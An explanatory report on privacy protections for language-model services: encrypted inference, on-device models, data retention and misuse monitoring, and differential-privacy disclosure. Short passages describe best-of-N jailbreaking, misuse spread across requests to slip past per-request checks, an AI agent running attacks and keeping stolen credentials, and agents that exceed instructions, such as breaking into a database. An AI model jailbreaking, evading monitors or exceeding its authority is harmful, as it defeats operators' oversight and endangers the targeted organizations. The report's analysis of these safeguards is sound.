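The device must subtract the mask's product with the weights from the server's result, and for a whole weight matrix, computing that product would normally take as long as the original multiplication. In *Maverick*, Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) avoid this by building each mask from a few pieces whose products with the weights are already known. The server does only ordinary arithmetic. In a test on a model with 72 billion weights, the trusted side spent 19–27 milliseconds per token, not counting the time spent preparing masks in advance.

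But every masked multiplication requires a round trip, and a model performs many of these multiplications for each token. Merbaum and colleagues therefore consider the private mode practical only over very fast connections, such as those between a TEE and unprotected chips in the same data center. The mode also works only for models with public weights.

### Belfort's encrypted chatbot

A 2026 tutorial, *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi), describes running language models on encrypted prompts as an emerging research area with open questions. On November 30, 2026, the company Belfort Labs released Bel-0, a chatbot anyone can try in a browser. It runs Llama 3.1 8B entirely under homomorphic encryption on eight Nvidia B200 chips. De Poorter (2026) reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that the chatbot starts answering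 within five seconds and then generates about two tokens per second, over 20 times as fast as the best academic prototypes. Some of that speedup comes from the hardware, since Yu and colleagues and Fan and colleagues each used a single, older chip.

Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a slightly lower speed of 1.7 tokens per second. At that speed, the insurance appeal would take about three minutes. Prompts can be at most 128 tokens long, and the prompt and answer together can be at most 513. The chatbot can't take follow-up questions because it keeps no history. A 100-token answer uses about 1.4 MB of traffic, a tiny fraction of what the multiparty systems exchange.

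The preview isn't safe for sensitive information, because all its users share one secret key. Belfort has published the number from which it generates that key, so anyone who intercepts an encrypted prompt can decrypt it. Belfort chose a shared key to save storage, since the server needs a separate set of evaluation keys for each secret key, and each set takes up about 45 GB. Evaluation keys let the server compute on encrypted data but not decrypt it. Testers have used Bel-0 with their own keys, and Belfort says future versions will give every user or organization its own key.

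Belfort's public statements don't all make clear who holds the key in its preview. Its CEO, De Poorter, writes in the announcement that only the user holds the key to read the answer. That is not true of the preview, though the same announcement says to use it only with test data. The demo page invites people to ask "what you'd never tell the cloud" and offers sample questions about lab results, but it also warns them not to submit real sensitive data.

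Individual keys would fix the main problem but leave others. The server can still see the time, size and network address of each request. It could also run a different model from the one advertised, because Bel-0 provides no proof that the computation was correct. Users also have to trust the software that encrypts their prompts. In a browser, that software comes from Belfort's website, so a dishonest operator or an intruder could change it to send prompts unencrypted.

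### Running a model on the user's own device

A model that runs on the user's own computer needs no operator, so no operator can log the prompt, lose it in a breach or hand it to a court. The device still has to be secure, and the app has to keep the conversation on it. If the model searches the web, the search engine gets its queries.

The main drawback is limited capability, because the model has to fit in the device's memory. At one byte per weight, a model with 32 billion weights needs about 32 GB. Merbaum and colleagues tried to run one on a laptop with 30 GB of memory and no separate graphics chip, and a 128-token answer took close to an hour. They cite an estimate of $550,000 to $1 million for the hardware to run Kimi K3, a leading model with public weights.

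Smaller models can be good enough for some work. On SvelteBench, a developer's test of web programming, a compressed model with 26 billion weights scored 94.4% while running locally at 12.3 tokens per second. Dozens of larger hosted models scored 100%, so the test is too easy to show how much the compressed model differs from them on harder tasks.

By the same arithmetic, Bel-0's model needs only about 8 GB, so many people could run it on their own laptops and get the same answers without encryption. Homomorphic encryption would be more useful for models that are too large for a user's device or whose developers keep the weights secret. Belfort plans versions with 27 and 70 billion weights and aims by 2029 to make encrypted serving cheaper than running a model in-house.

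### Training data in the answers

None of these methods stops a model from revealing its training data. If Llama memorized a stranger's address, Bel-0 could compute an encrypted answer containing it, which the user's device would then decrypt. The usual filter on the server couldn't catch the address because the server can't read the answer. Users could choose not to run a filter on their own computers.

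The random noise that homomorphic encryption adds doesn't replace the noise that DP-SGD adds during training. Trivedi (2026), in *Engineering Secure AI Systems with Lattice-Based Cryptography and Large Language Models*, warns that the errors in encrypted data provide no differential privacy. A hospital that wants to protect both its patients' notes and its doctors' prompts would have to train the model with DP and encrypt the prompts.

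## Deleting prompts while still checking for misuse

Almost every chatbot still processes prompts in readable form, so its users' privacy depends heavily on what the operator keeps afterwards. Deleting everything immediately requires no new cryptography, but it removes evidence that could reveal that someone is preparing a cyberattack. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both changed what they offer business customers because of this conflict.

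### What an operator may keep

An operator can keep four kinds of data from a conversation:

- the content, meaning prompts, attached files and answers
- metadata, such as the account, the time, and any labels that software has given the content
- flagged conversations, which an automatic check has marked as possible misuse and which operators often keep for longer
- de-identified derivatives, such as training text without names, or statistics about what people use the model for

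By default, OpenAI logs content and metadata from its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, or longer if the law requires it or someone needs protection from harm.

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a promise not to store content after the model has processed a request. At OpenAI, only customers the company has approved can get it. It keeps their content out of the abuse logs and overrides any instruction to save an answer for later. OpenAI lists several exceptions:

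- Some features need storage to work. Uploaded files and saved conversations stay until the customer deletes them, even with ZDR on.
- An answer that the model writes in the background stays on disk for about ten minutes so that the customer can collect it. Encrypted intermediate results from a prompt can stay on the machine that computed them for up to 24 hours.
- If software detects a possible image of child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for staff to review, because the law requires it to report such material.
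- If the model passes data to another company's tool, that company's retention rules apply.

The promise also covers content but not metadata, so a label such as "possible hacking" can apparently stay in the logs after the prompt is deleted. Anthropic has similar exceptions, and its ZDR agreements don't cover beta products by default.

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective, points out that OpenAI promises to keep content from its "personnel", but OpenAI's automated systems still read every prompt.

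A customer can't check whether an operator keeps this promise, because the model's response looks the same whether the server deletes the prompt or copies it. Even Dragos's test exposed violations only where somebody used a planted secret. An ordinary ZDR agreement provides no evidence of deletion, though a TEE running published code could provide some.

### Misuse that shows only across requests

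The safety checks that operators originally used with ZDR examine one request at a time, so they can miss misuse spread across several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a student or a system administrator, but together they may be preparation for an attack.

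Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes another case, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 worked. An operator that keeps a record of earlier attempts can stop the attacker long before the 300th.

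A thief using stolen passwords or access keys can likewise send requests that look ordinary one by one. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

If an operator deleted the text and kept only labels, Houze's two questions might each be labeled "ordinary security question", and nothing in the labels would connect them. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), is more optimistic about such indicators, which security teams have used for decades. Gogia still considers some stored record unavoidable, because no system can detect behavior over time without retaining some information.

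### Anthropic's 30-day rule

According to an April 2, 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic had completed an internal report on how new retention rules could improve its safeguards. On June 9, it began requiring 30 days of retention for Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with extra safeguards. The rule applied on every platform, including other companies' clouds, so businesses that had zero data retention (ZDR) had to give it up to use these models.

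By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, for example after an automatic system has flagged it. Each time they do, it is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic called the rule "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers" and a risk to its business, but said it was essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. Anthropic has not explained why detecting them takes 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the company argues only for storing data for "a meaningful period of time".

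Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes customers' practical objections. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Other rules restrict who may see privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports or information that could move a share price. These companies already monitor their own staff and mostly accepted the case for monitoring AI, but they objected to Anthropic's employees doing the reviewing.

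Other companies were more worried about their intellectual property. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reports that large companies, including these three, have started to demand new guarantees, or to reduce or stop their use of models, because they fear that Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from their work. Anthropic says that it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and that the 30-day rule had nothing to do with training. A safety log is not a training set, but customers have to take the operator's word that it is never used as one, and the Navier–Stokes dispute shows how hard it is to settle such a question afterwards.

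### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On August 19, OpenAI previewed a system that it said would let it keep offering ZDR for its most capable models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, The Wall Street Journal read the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers. Convective, drawing on OpenAI's technical guide, dates the start of the rollout to September 22. Private Safety Processing works roughly as follows:

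1. The model answers a request, and the usual automatic check examines that exchange by itself.
2. If the check refers the exchange for further analysis, or a sampling rule happens to select it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage.
3. The record stays there for 30 days, and the customer must not set it to expire sooner. OpenAI keeps an index showing where the record is, but no copy of it.
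4. Automated systems read related records together to look for patterns. If the customer has chosen to manage its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt them.
5. If the systems find a risk, OpenAI receives its category and severity without any of the text, and decides whether to act, for instance by restricting the account. The customer receives the full alert.
6. The customer investigates with its own records. It can choose to show some of them to OpenAI, for example to appeal a decision.

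Step 2 limits how much text anyone stores, but it may also limit what the system can detect. Suppose the first check found nothing wrong with either of Houze's questions, and the sampling rule independently gave each such exchange a 10% chance of being selected. The system would then have both questions to compare only 1% of the time. OpenAI's real sampling rate may be higher, and its rule may select related exchanges together.

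"Zero" is also a confusing word here, since up to 30 days of prompts are now stored somewhere they weren't before. Convective reminds customers that their own access controls and retention policies have to cover these records. A thief who broke into the customer's storage and got the keys could read the records, and a court could order the customer to produce them.

OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw ZDR. Its current rules describe these arrangements for API customers:

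| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers are stored | Whether OpenAI's staff may read them |
|---|---|---|
| Default | OpenAI's logs, for up to 30 days | The rules don't exclude it |
| ZDR | Nowhere, apart from the exceptions above | Only suspected images of child sexual abuse |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Selected exchanges, in the customer's storage | Only suspected images of child sexual abuse |
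| Private Retention | OpenAI's encrypted logs | Suspected images of child sexual abuse, and anything the law requires staff to review |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep exchanges that its software flags as possible violations | Yes, if flagged |

OpenAI can move a customer to either of the last two arrangements for a given model with advance written notice. For Safety Retention, it must also consider the change reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A hospital that signs up for ZDR therefore can't assume it will have ZDR on every future model. The exception for legally required review makes sense only if OpenAI can decrypt the logs, at least with the customer's help.

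### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), its own alternative to the 30-day rule. It says it designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security cautions that these customers were large buyers who chose to take part and don't represent the whole market.

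EFS stores prompts and answers in the customer's cloud account. The customer can encrypt them with its own keys, decide who has access, and log each access. Automated systems analyze a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They also look for agents that exceed their instructions, such as one that breaks into an internal database to finish a task.

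When the systems find possible misuse, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. According to Pogorelec, it contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team retrieves it and investigates. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't review the conversations, and neither company may train on them. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the checks, and the data stays within its systems.

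EFS seems to store more than OpenAI's system does, because the customer keeps the traffic in general, not just a selection. That should make it easier to connect requests that looked harmless individually. But Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long the rolling window is. Help Net Security points out that customers need to know this to judge what an attacker could hide by spreading the work over a longer period.

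The protections are also optional. Customers have to turn on their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review separately. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

EFS entered public beta in November. Pogorelec reports that it is available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and that support for Microsoft Foundry is coming. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the list of models under the 30-day rule, now includes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Until EFS is ready for them, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ordinary ZDR for internal work.

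That concession is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention is essential. Anthropic still checks each request from these customers, but it has accepted months without the stored history it says it needs. It may reasonably consider large, known businesses less risky than the average customer, but stolen credentials are one of its main worries, and thieves steal them from large businesses too.

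### Who investigates, and who can check

Both systems make the customer the main investigator. This works well if someone steals a bank's access key, because the bank wants to catch the thief and its staff can legally read the records. It works less well if the customer is the attacker. OpenAI would still receive a category and a severity and could cut the customer off. Anthropic's announcement describes flags that go straight to the customer and mentions no equivalent report to Anthropic, though Anthropic's real-time checks might still catch the activity.

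If OpenAI acts on a misuse signal without having the text, it could wrongly suspend a company that tests its clients' defenses, and the company might have to reveal a client's secrets to get its account back. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems.

Storing the records with the customer lets the customer check part of the promise. A customer that logs access to its storage and keys can see when the operator's software fetched a record. It can't see what the software did with the text after decrypting it, or whether the operator kept another copy when the prompt first arrived. When OpenAI previewed its system, The Next Web pointed out that nobody outside the company could confirm that staff never read the content. OpenAI has since published a technical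 white paper, but the paper doesn't prove that the company runs the system as described. Tetali argues that encryption, TEEs and attestation can give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and customers would need evidence of that kind to stop relying on the operator's word.

### Consumer plans

None of this protects someone who types an insurance appeal into an ordinary chatbot account. Axios reported in August that OpenAI's ZDR doesn't apply to its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and under its current rules OpenAI still offers it only to approved business customers. Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations before June, so its 30-day rule changed nothing for them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that the rule would still apply to non-enterprise subscribers, and the November beta includes no consumer plan.

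A business customer's employees have their prompts better protected from the operator's staff, but their employer's security team may now hold a month of those prompts.

### Summarizing usage without reading chats

Operators also want to know what people use their models for, and they can learn this without identifying individual users. Anthropic does this with a system called Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., *Clio*, 2024). A language model writes a short description of each conversation, with instructions to leave out personal details. Software converts the descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones. A model then gives each group a title and a summary, such as "help with insurance appeals". Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, and another check looks for personal details in the remaining summaries. Analysts can see the groups but not the conversations in them.

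These layers make a leak unlikely, but none sets a mathematical limit on it. Each depends on a model's judgment or on a minimum group size. If hundreds of people in Tarn Hollow asked a chatbot how to help their only veterinarian through multiple sclerosis, the group would meet the minimum size, and the final check would have to flag "a small town's only veterinarian" as identifying someone.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to summarize conversations with a DP guarantee. The method groups the conversations using a clustering algorithm that adds noise, then picks keywords for each group from noisy counts. A language model writes each group's summary from those keywords alone, so this step is post-processing and doesn't weaken the guarantee. If 400 conversations in a group contribute the word "insurer" and one contributes "cisplatin", noise of about 10 barely affects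 the first count but hides the second.

If the unit of privacy is one conversation, the guarantee is much weaker for someone with hundreds of conversations, and a veterinarian whom several hundred neighbors ask about could still appear in a summary. The noise also makes the summaries less detailed, because it hides rare topics along with rare people.

DP summaries can't replace the misuse checks, either. Clio has helped Anthropic find groups of accounts that were producing spam together, but that pattern involves many conversations, and a single careful attacker has only a few. DP keeps any one person's conversations from noticeably changing the result, so it will hide that attacker as well as it hides the patient.

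## What a privacy disclosure should contain

A hospital buying a model can't tell from the phrase "trained with differential privacy" how well the model protects patients. The phrase is true of a model with ε = 0.5 for each patient, which gives patients strong protection, and of one with ε = 500 for each sentence, which gives them essentially none. The terms "private inference" and "zero data retention" leave out just as much.

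### The proposal for an epsilon registry

*Differential Privacy in Practice* (Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan, 2019) examines how organizations choose ε. In 2016, Dwork, one of the inventors of DP, and her co-authors interviewed 11 people at seven organizations, which were all the users of DP they knew of. Three of the organizations were technology companies, and the others worked in government, telecommunications, energy and academic research.

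The organizations interviewed had no agreed method for choosing ε. One estimated how likely an attacker was to identify someone from repeated reports, and chose an ε to prevent that. Another took the ε of an earlier system and adjusted it until the results were equally useful. Others ran simulations until the output was accurate enough for the product. Of these methods, only the first put privacy ahead of accuracy. One interviewee called their total ε of 0.1 "an arbitrary choice", and another organization was considering an ε of 1, 2 or 4 per year.

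Dwork and colleagues proposed the Epsilon Registry, a public record of the choices firms make when they use differential privacy (DP), including the privacy parameter ε. They expected developers to learn from each other's entries, and outsiders to compare firms and put pressure on those with weak protection. If a firm doesn't publish its ε, it can advertise DP while using a value so large that it protects nobody, a practice they call privacy theatre.

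Their registry would hold much more than ε, because a large ε can mean very different things. Suppose a database records who flosses. Publishing everyone's name and flossing habits has an infinite ε, but so does publishing only the exact number of people who floss, which reveals far less. An entry would therefore describe the ways the data could leak, the unit of privacy, the ε for each unit, and how quickly privacy loss accumulates. It would also give the variant of DP, any point at which the organization stops using the data, and the reasons for these choices.

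Dwork and colleagues doubted that firms would volunteer this information, so they argued for a law requiring it.

### What twelve experts would put on a label

Even specialists can misread a vague disclosure. *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu et al., 2026) cites a data release on urban mobility that described its unit of privacy confusingly. Other differential privacy researchers concluded that the guarantee was weaker than claimed, and the team behind the release had to publish a clarification.

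Dibia and colleagues interviewed 12 experts, each with at least five years of experience in DP, about what a standard label should contain. The table combines their answers with counts from a 2025 preprint of the same study. The experts named items without prompting and then rated only those, so a low count doesn't mean the others objected.

| Item | Experts who named it | Important for the public? (yes–no) | Important for technical readers? (yes–no) |
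|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 8–12, counted together with δ | 8–2 | 9–1 |
| δ | 8–12, counted together with ε | 1–2 | 3–0 |
| Unit of privacy | 8–12 | 6–2 | 7–0 |
| Accuracy after adding noise | 4–7 | 2–3 | 5–0 |
| Method of adding noise | 4–7 | 0–4 | 4–0 |
| Settings such as the clipping norm | 4–7 | 0–4 | 4–0 |
| Where the noise is added (on devices or centrally) | 1–3 | 3–0 | 3–0 |
| Results of test attacks | 1–3 | 2–0 | 2–0 |

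Seven experts said people often overlook the unit of privacy. One hoped a label would make companies admit that their "user-level" protection really covers a device.

The experts disagreed about acceptable values of ε and δ. Five considered an ε of 4 or less ideal or common, two accepted up to 10, and one accepted up to 20 for data with many attributes. For δ, one expert suggested 1/√n, where n is the number of records. With a million records that is 0.001, so in the worst case a computation could expose 1,000 records outright and still satisfy that δ. Another suggested 1/(n log n), or about 7 × 10⁻⁸ for a million records, which is much closer to the usual advice.

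Experts also disagreed about whether a disclosure should include accuracy. Some thought people deserve to know whether their data will produce anything useful, but one worried that organizations would use accuracy figures to talk people into accepting less privacy.

Dibia and colleagues then drafted a label with a simple layer for everyone and a detailed one for specialists, but they have not evaluated it. The online version, *Differential Privacy Deployment Facts*, uses values published by Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, of ρ = 3.85 and δ = 10⁻⁷ for one user's data from one day. These values convert to an ε of about 19.6 by the formula used earlier for Gboard. The protection is even weaker for someone who reads Wikipedia every day, so a label needs the words "per day" next to the number.

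### The registry and its deployment card

In 2024, the Irish company Oblivious began building a registry like the one Dwork and colleagues had proposed. The company continued the work with OpenDP, an open-source project led from Harvard, and the registry opened to the public in September 2025. By December it had over 30 entries (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025, *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*). NIST has proposed hosting it, and the presentation *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (2026) gives about August 2026 as the planned launch date for the NIST-hosted version.

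Each entry is a "deployment card", which an organization can fill in at one of three levels of detail. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, describe the levels in their prototype:

- **Tier 1** gives the name, the organization, the purpose, the year, and the region and sector of the data.
- **Tier 2** adds the variant of DP, its parameters, the unit of privacy and the place where noise is added. It also states whether the organization publishes results once or repeatedly.
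- **Tier 3** adds the exact definition of neighboring datasets, any figures published without noise, and whom people have to trust. It also covers how the privacy losses add up, what the organization did with the raw data beforehand, and why it made its choices.

OpenDP's *Deployments Registry* warns that a higher tier means an entry discloses more, not that the deployment protects privacy better. Under the February 2026 plan, editors would check whether an entry is complete but would not judge the deployment itself.

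The card suits published statistics better than AI models. The prototype had no separate field for accuracy, so some of the 16 practitioners who tried it guessed at accuracy from the size of the population. They also noticed that few of its 21 entries were machine-learning models. One knew of large companies that train models with DP and suspected the companies don't report it because they aren't confident the protection works.

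Several practitioners doubted that organizations would contribute. Filling in a card takes time, and somebody has to keep it current because companies change their settings often. Announcing that an organization protects sensitive data also reveals that it has such data. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest that DP software could automatically save the settings in the card's format, which would reduce the work and let others check the entry against the code.

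### What NIST asks an evaluator to check

NIST published its guidelines for evaluating DP guarantees, SP 800-226, in March 2025. A summary by a compliance vendor, Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, lists several things to check besides the privacy parameters:

- **The query model.** An organization may publish one set of results or let analysts keep asking questions. If analysts can keep asking, the evaluator needs to know the limit on total privacy loss.
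- **The trust model.** The evaluator needs to know whether a central server or each user's device adds the noise, because this determines who can see the exact data.
- **Bias.** Noise and later corrections can distort results. Suppose ten towns have no cases of a disease, and the publisher adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each count. About half the counts become negative. If the publisher replaces these with zero, the ten towns will appear to have about eight cases in total.
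- **Security of the raw data.** A thief who copies a hospital's patient notes can ignore whatever noise the hospital added when training its model.

### What to disclose for each technique

A developer that uses DP should disclose the following:

- **ε and δ**, with the definition of neighboring datasets that they assume.
- **The unit of privacy**, and how far the guarantee weakens for a person or document that spans several units.
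- **The stage** at which the developer applied DP, such as pretraining or fine-tuning.
- **The data left unprotected**, such as the pretraining data of a model that the developer only fine-tuned with DP.
- **The accounting method**, including how the program picked its batches and whether ε covers trial runs.
- **Audit results**, with the type of attack, the number of canaries and the lower bound on ε. A developer whose attack failed should report that it found nothing, and not that nothing leaks.
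- **The cost in accuracy**, ideally measured against the same model trained without DP, with separate results for small groups.

A developer who picks settings by trying them on private data can leak information through that choice, even though nobody publishes the results of the trial runs. Dwork and colleagues give an extreme example of this, in which a researcher publishes one statistic if a certain politician is in the data and a different one otherwise. Even if both statistics have enough noise, the choice between them reveals whether the politician is there. A developer's choice of settings usually reveals far less.

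The other techniques need different details. The last column gives an example of what a vague claim can hide.

| Technique | What to disclose | What a vague claim can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning data | Kinds of detail removed, share missed on similar text, treatment of duplicates | A filter for names and numbers may leave in jobs and illnesses |
| Federated learning | Whether the server can read single updates, who adds noise, how often a device takes part | Updates can reveal words that never left the phone as text |
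| Protected hardware | What the hardware attests, who can verify it and when, what runs outside it | NEAR AI ran some agents outside its TEE |
| Computing on encrypted data | Who holds the keys, what the server still sees, whether users can check which model ran | All users of Belfort's preview share one secret key |
| Retention limits | Periods, exceptions and human access, separately for content, metadata, flagged conversations and de-identified text | OpenAI's "zero" retention doesn't cover metadata |

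"Independently verifiable" is too vague a description of protected hardware, because it could mean that any user with the right software can check the attestation, that only business customers can, or that only an auditor whom the operator pays can. The operator should say which of these is true, whether a user's device completes the check before it sends the prompt, and whether outsiders can read the attested code. The disclosure should also list what lies outside the protected hardware, including logs, monitoring dashboards and other companies' tools that receive part of the conversation.

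A disclosure that gives a retention period, such as "30 days", should also say when the period starts and list everything that can extend it. It should say who may open a conversation and for what reason. An operator could also publish how many conversations its staff opened in the past year, since users can't tell from a rule that allows access "when necessary" how often it happens.

Every disclosure should name the model or service version and carry a date. An accurate description of last year's settings can be false today.

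### Two statements for VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma shows how much the phrase "trained with differential privacy" can leave out even when a developer has published most of the details. An accurate version for experts could read:

> Google pretrained VaultGemma (1 billion weights, released September 2025) with DP-SGD from the first step. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one training sequence of 1,024 tokens. It weakens for people, documents and repeated passages that span several sequences. At seven sequences it is ε = 14 and δ = 0.0009, and at eleven or more it guarantees nothing. Google sampled some documents up to seven times. Training took 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences. The program approximated Poisson sampling, padding small batches and trimming large ones. The guarantee doesn't cover the text used to build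 the tokenizer, data used in later fine-tuning, or prompts. Google found no memorization in about a million randomly sampled passages. Outside researchers extracted 7.6% of 14,460 passages chosen for being repeated and easy to extract. Neither test gives a lower bound on ε. VaultGemma answered 11% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without DP. Differences in data and design between the models explain part of that gap.

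A complete version would also name the accounting software and state whether ε covers trial runs on the same data.

For users, the statement could be much shorter:

> We trained VaultGemma so that no single passage of up to about 750 words could influence it much. The model is very unlikely to reveal your phone number if it was in only one of those passages, but it might if your number was on several web pages. This training doesn't protect what you type into an app that uses VaultGemma, because the company that runs the app decides what to keep. VaultGemma also knows fewer facts than similar models, so its answers are worth checking.

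The phrase "very unlikely" is based on the same calculation as the earlier phone number example. With ε = 2 instead of 8, training on the passage can raise a one-in-ten-million chance of guessing the number to at most about 7.4 in ten million. The phrase would be misleading for something easier to guess, such as a blood type.

The short version leaves out ε, although most of the experts Dibia and colleagues consulted thought the public should see it. Curious readers could find it through a link to the expert version. Experiments are needed to determine whether users would understand either version.

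### Objections to disclosure

A disclosure should state ε and the unit of data it covers in the same sentence, because people can be misled when they compare values without that context. Gboard's German model has an ε of 7.1 that covers all the training data on a device, while VaultGemma's ε of 2 covers 1,024 tokens, so the lower number doesn't by itself mean stronger privacy. Two of Dibia and colleagues' experts raised concerns about such comparisons. Omitting ε is worse than omitting the unit, because readers then can't rule out a value of 500.

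A related worry is that developers will copy whatever is popular. One practitioner told Nanayakkara and colleagues that a registry would show what others had done without any discussion of whether it was wise. A registry could encourage copying, but even without a complete one, engineers already treat the few values scattered across blogs and spreadsheets as benchmarks, as Altman and colleagues point out. If developers published their reasons, engineers would at least have a way to tell a considered choice from an arbitrary one.

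Publishing the details of DP training mostly doesn't help attackers, because the guarantee holds even against someone who knows the whole method and everything else except the random noise. Some firms may stay vague because they believe otherwise. A small exception is a setting chosen by looking at private data, such as a clipping norm equal to the median gradient length, which can itself reveal something. The developer should include that choice in the privacy accounting before publishing the value.

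The objection is stronger for protected hardware and stored prompts, where a list of what is unprotected also shows a thief where to look. Operators can reasonably keep a flaw secret until they fix it, but they should disclose that an unprotected log exists, because customers need to know about it to decide what to type.

A dated statement that lists its exceptions is easier to keep true than a vague claim, and easier to correct when somebody finds a mistake. Vague claims can also be false, and they often promise more, as Google's product page for VaultGemma did. Precision still carries a legal risk, as lawyers may point out, because a precise statement is easier to prove false. If a developer publishes ε = 2 and turns out to have shuffled its batches, a court could examine that specific error. One practitioner also warned that regulators could use disclosures against the firms that make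 them.

The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure exposes open developers to more criticism than secretive ones. Critics can calculate exactly how VaultGemma's guarantee fails for repeated text because Google published the numbers, but they can't do this for a developer that published nothing, even if its model leaks far more. One practitioner feared that organizations with weaker protection would stay out of the registry to avoid looking bad.

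Nanayakkara and colleagues partly answer this objection in *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025). The practitioners in their study thought more highly of deployments that disclosed more, although the researchers had told them that the tiers don't measure quality. One assumed the worst wherever information was missing. But the study had 16 participants, most of them experts, recruited through the researchers' professional networks. A customer who has never heard of ε may well prefer a product without a worrying disclosure. The law that Dwork and colleagues propose would address the objection better than reputation can, as long as it also covered developers that don't use DP.

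### When a developer uses none of these techniques

A developer that trained its model without DP should say so. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the model lacks DP or the developer just didn't mention it. A registry of DP deployments can't solve this problem because it lists only organizations that use DP. One practitioner wanted to know how often organizations that claim to protect privacy actually use DP, then realized that the registry couldn't be used to find out.

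There are good reasons not to use DP. It can cost a model many of its facts, and a developer may reasonably decide that removing duplicates and masking personal details is enough for text that is already public. Stating the choice doesn't require an apology:

> We did not use differential privacy to train this model. We removed duplicate documents and masked some personal details, but the model may still repeat text from its training data. Our servers process your prompts in readable form, and we keep them for 30 days.

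Users need to know whether the model could repeat somebody's personal details and who can read what they type, especially when the protection is weak. Developers don't need to list every technique they left out, since few users would benefit from learning that a chatbot doesn't use homomorphic encryption. A company has little reason to disclose weak protection while its competitors publish only "we take your privacy seriously", so a rule that applied to all of them would work better than asking them to be candid.

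## How people understand privacy disclosures

An accurate disclosure can still mislead people who misread it. In most experiments on this, researchers describe an imaginary situation, show each participant a short text about how an organization protects data, and ask what they expect and whether they would share their own data.

### Protected from whom?

*I need a better description* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021) reports two such surveys, with 2,424 American online workers in total. Participants imagined giving their salary to a pay transparency project or their medical records to a research charity. In the first survey, 1,216 participants said which possible leaks they would want to understand better before deciding whether to share their data. The table compares their answers with what DP typically prevents.

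| Possible leak | People who wanted to know more | Noise added on each device (local DP) | Noise added by the organization (central DP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another organization gets the data | 60% | Protects | Doesn't protect |
| The organization itself sees the data | 55% | Protects | Doesn't protect |
| Hackers steal the data | 52% | Protects | Doesn't protect |
| A data analyst sees the data | 44% | Protects | Doesn't protect |
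| Published graphs reveal the data | 41% | Protects | Protects |
| Police get the data with a court order | 40% | Protects | Doesn't protect |

Central DP therefore protects against only one of the six leaks, one that relatively few people asked about. A model trained with DP-SGD falls under central DP because the developer holds the original data.

For the second survey, Cummings and colleagues collected 76 descriptions of DP from companies, news outlets and academic papers, and condensed them into six. These included a description of DP as "the gold standard in data privacy and protection" and an explanation that it adds statistical noise. Each of the 1,208 participants read one of the six or nothing about privacy protection. No description made people significantly more willing to share, though the survey was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

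The descriptions did change what people expected. Those who read the "gold standard" sentence had almost twice the odds of believing that hackers couldn't get their data. That belief is correct under local DP but not under typical central DP, and the sentence doesn't specify which one the organization uses. Most of the 76 real descriptions didn't either, so for companies' systems the researchers generally had to look in technical documentation.

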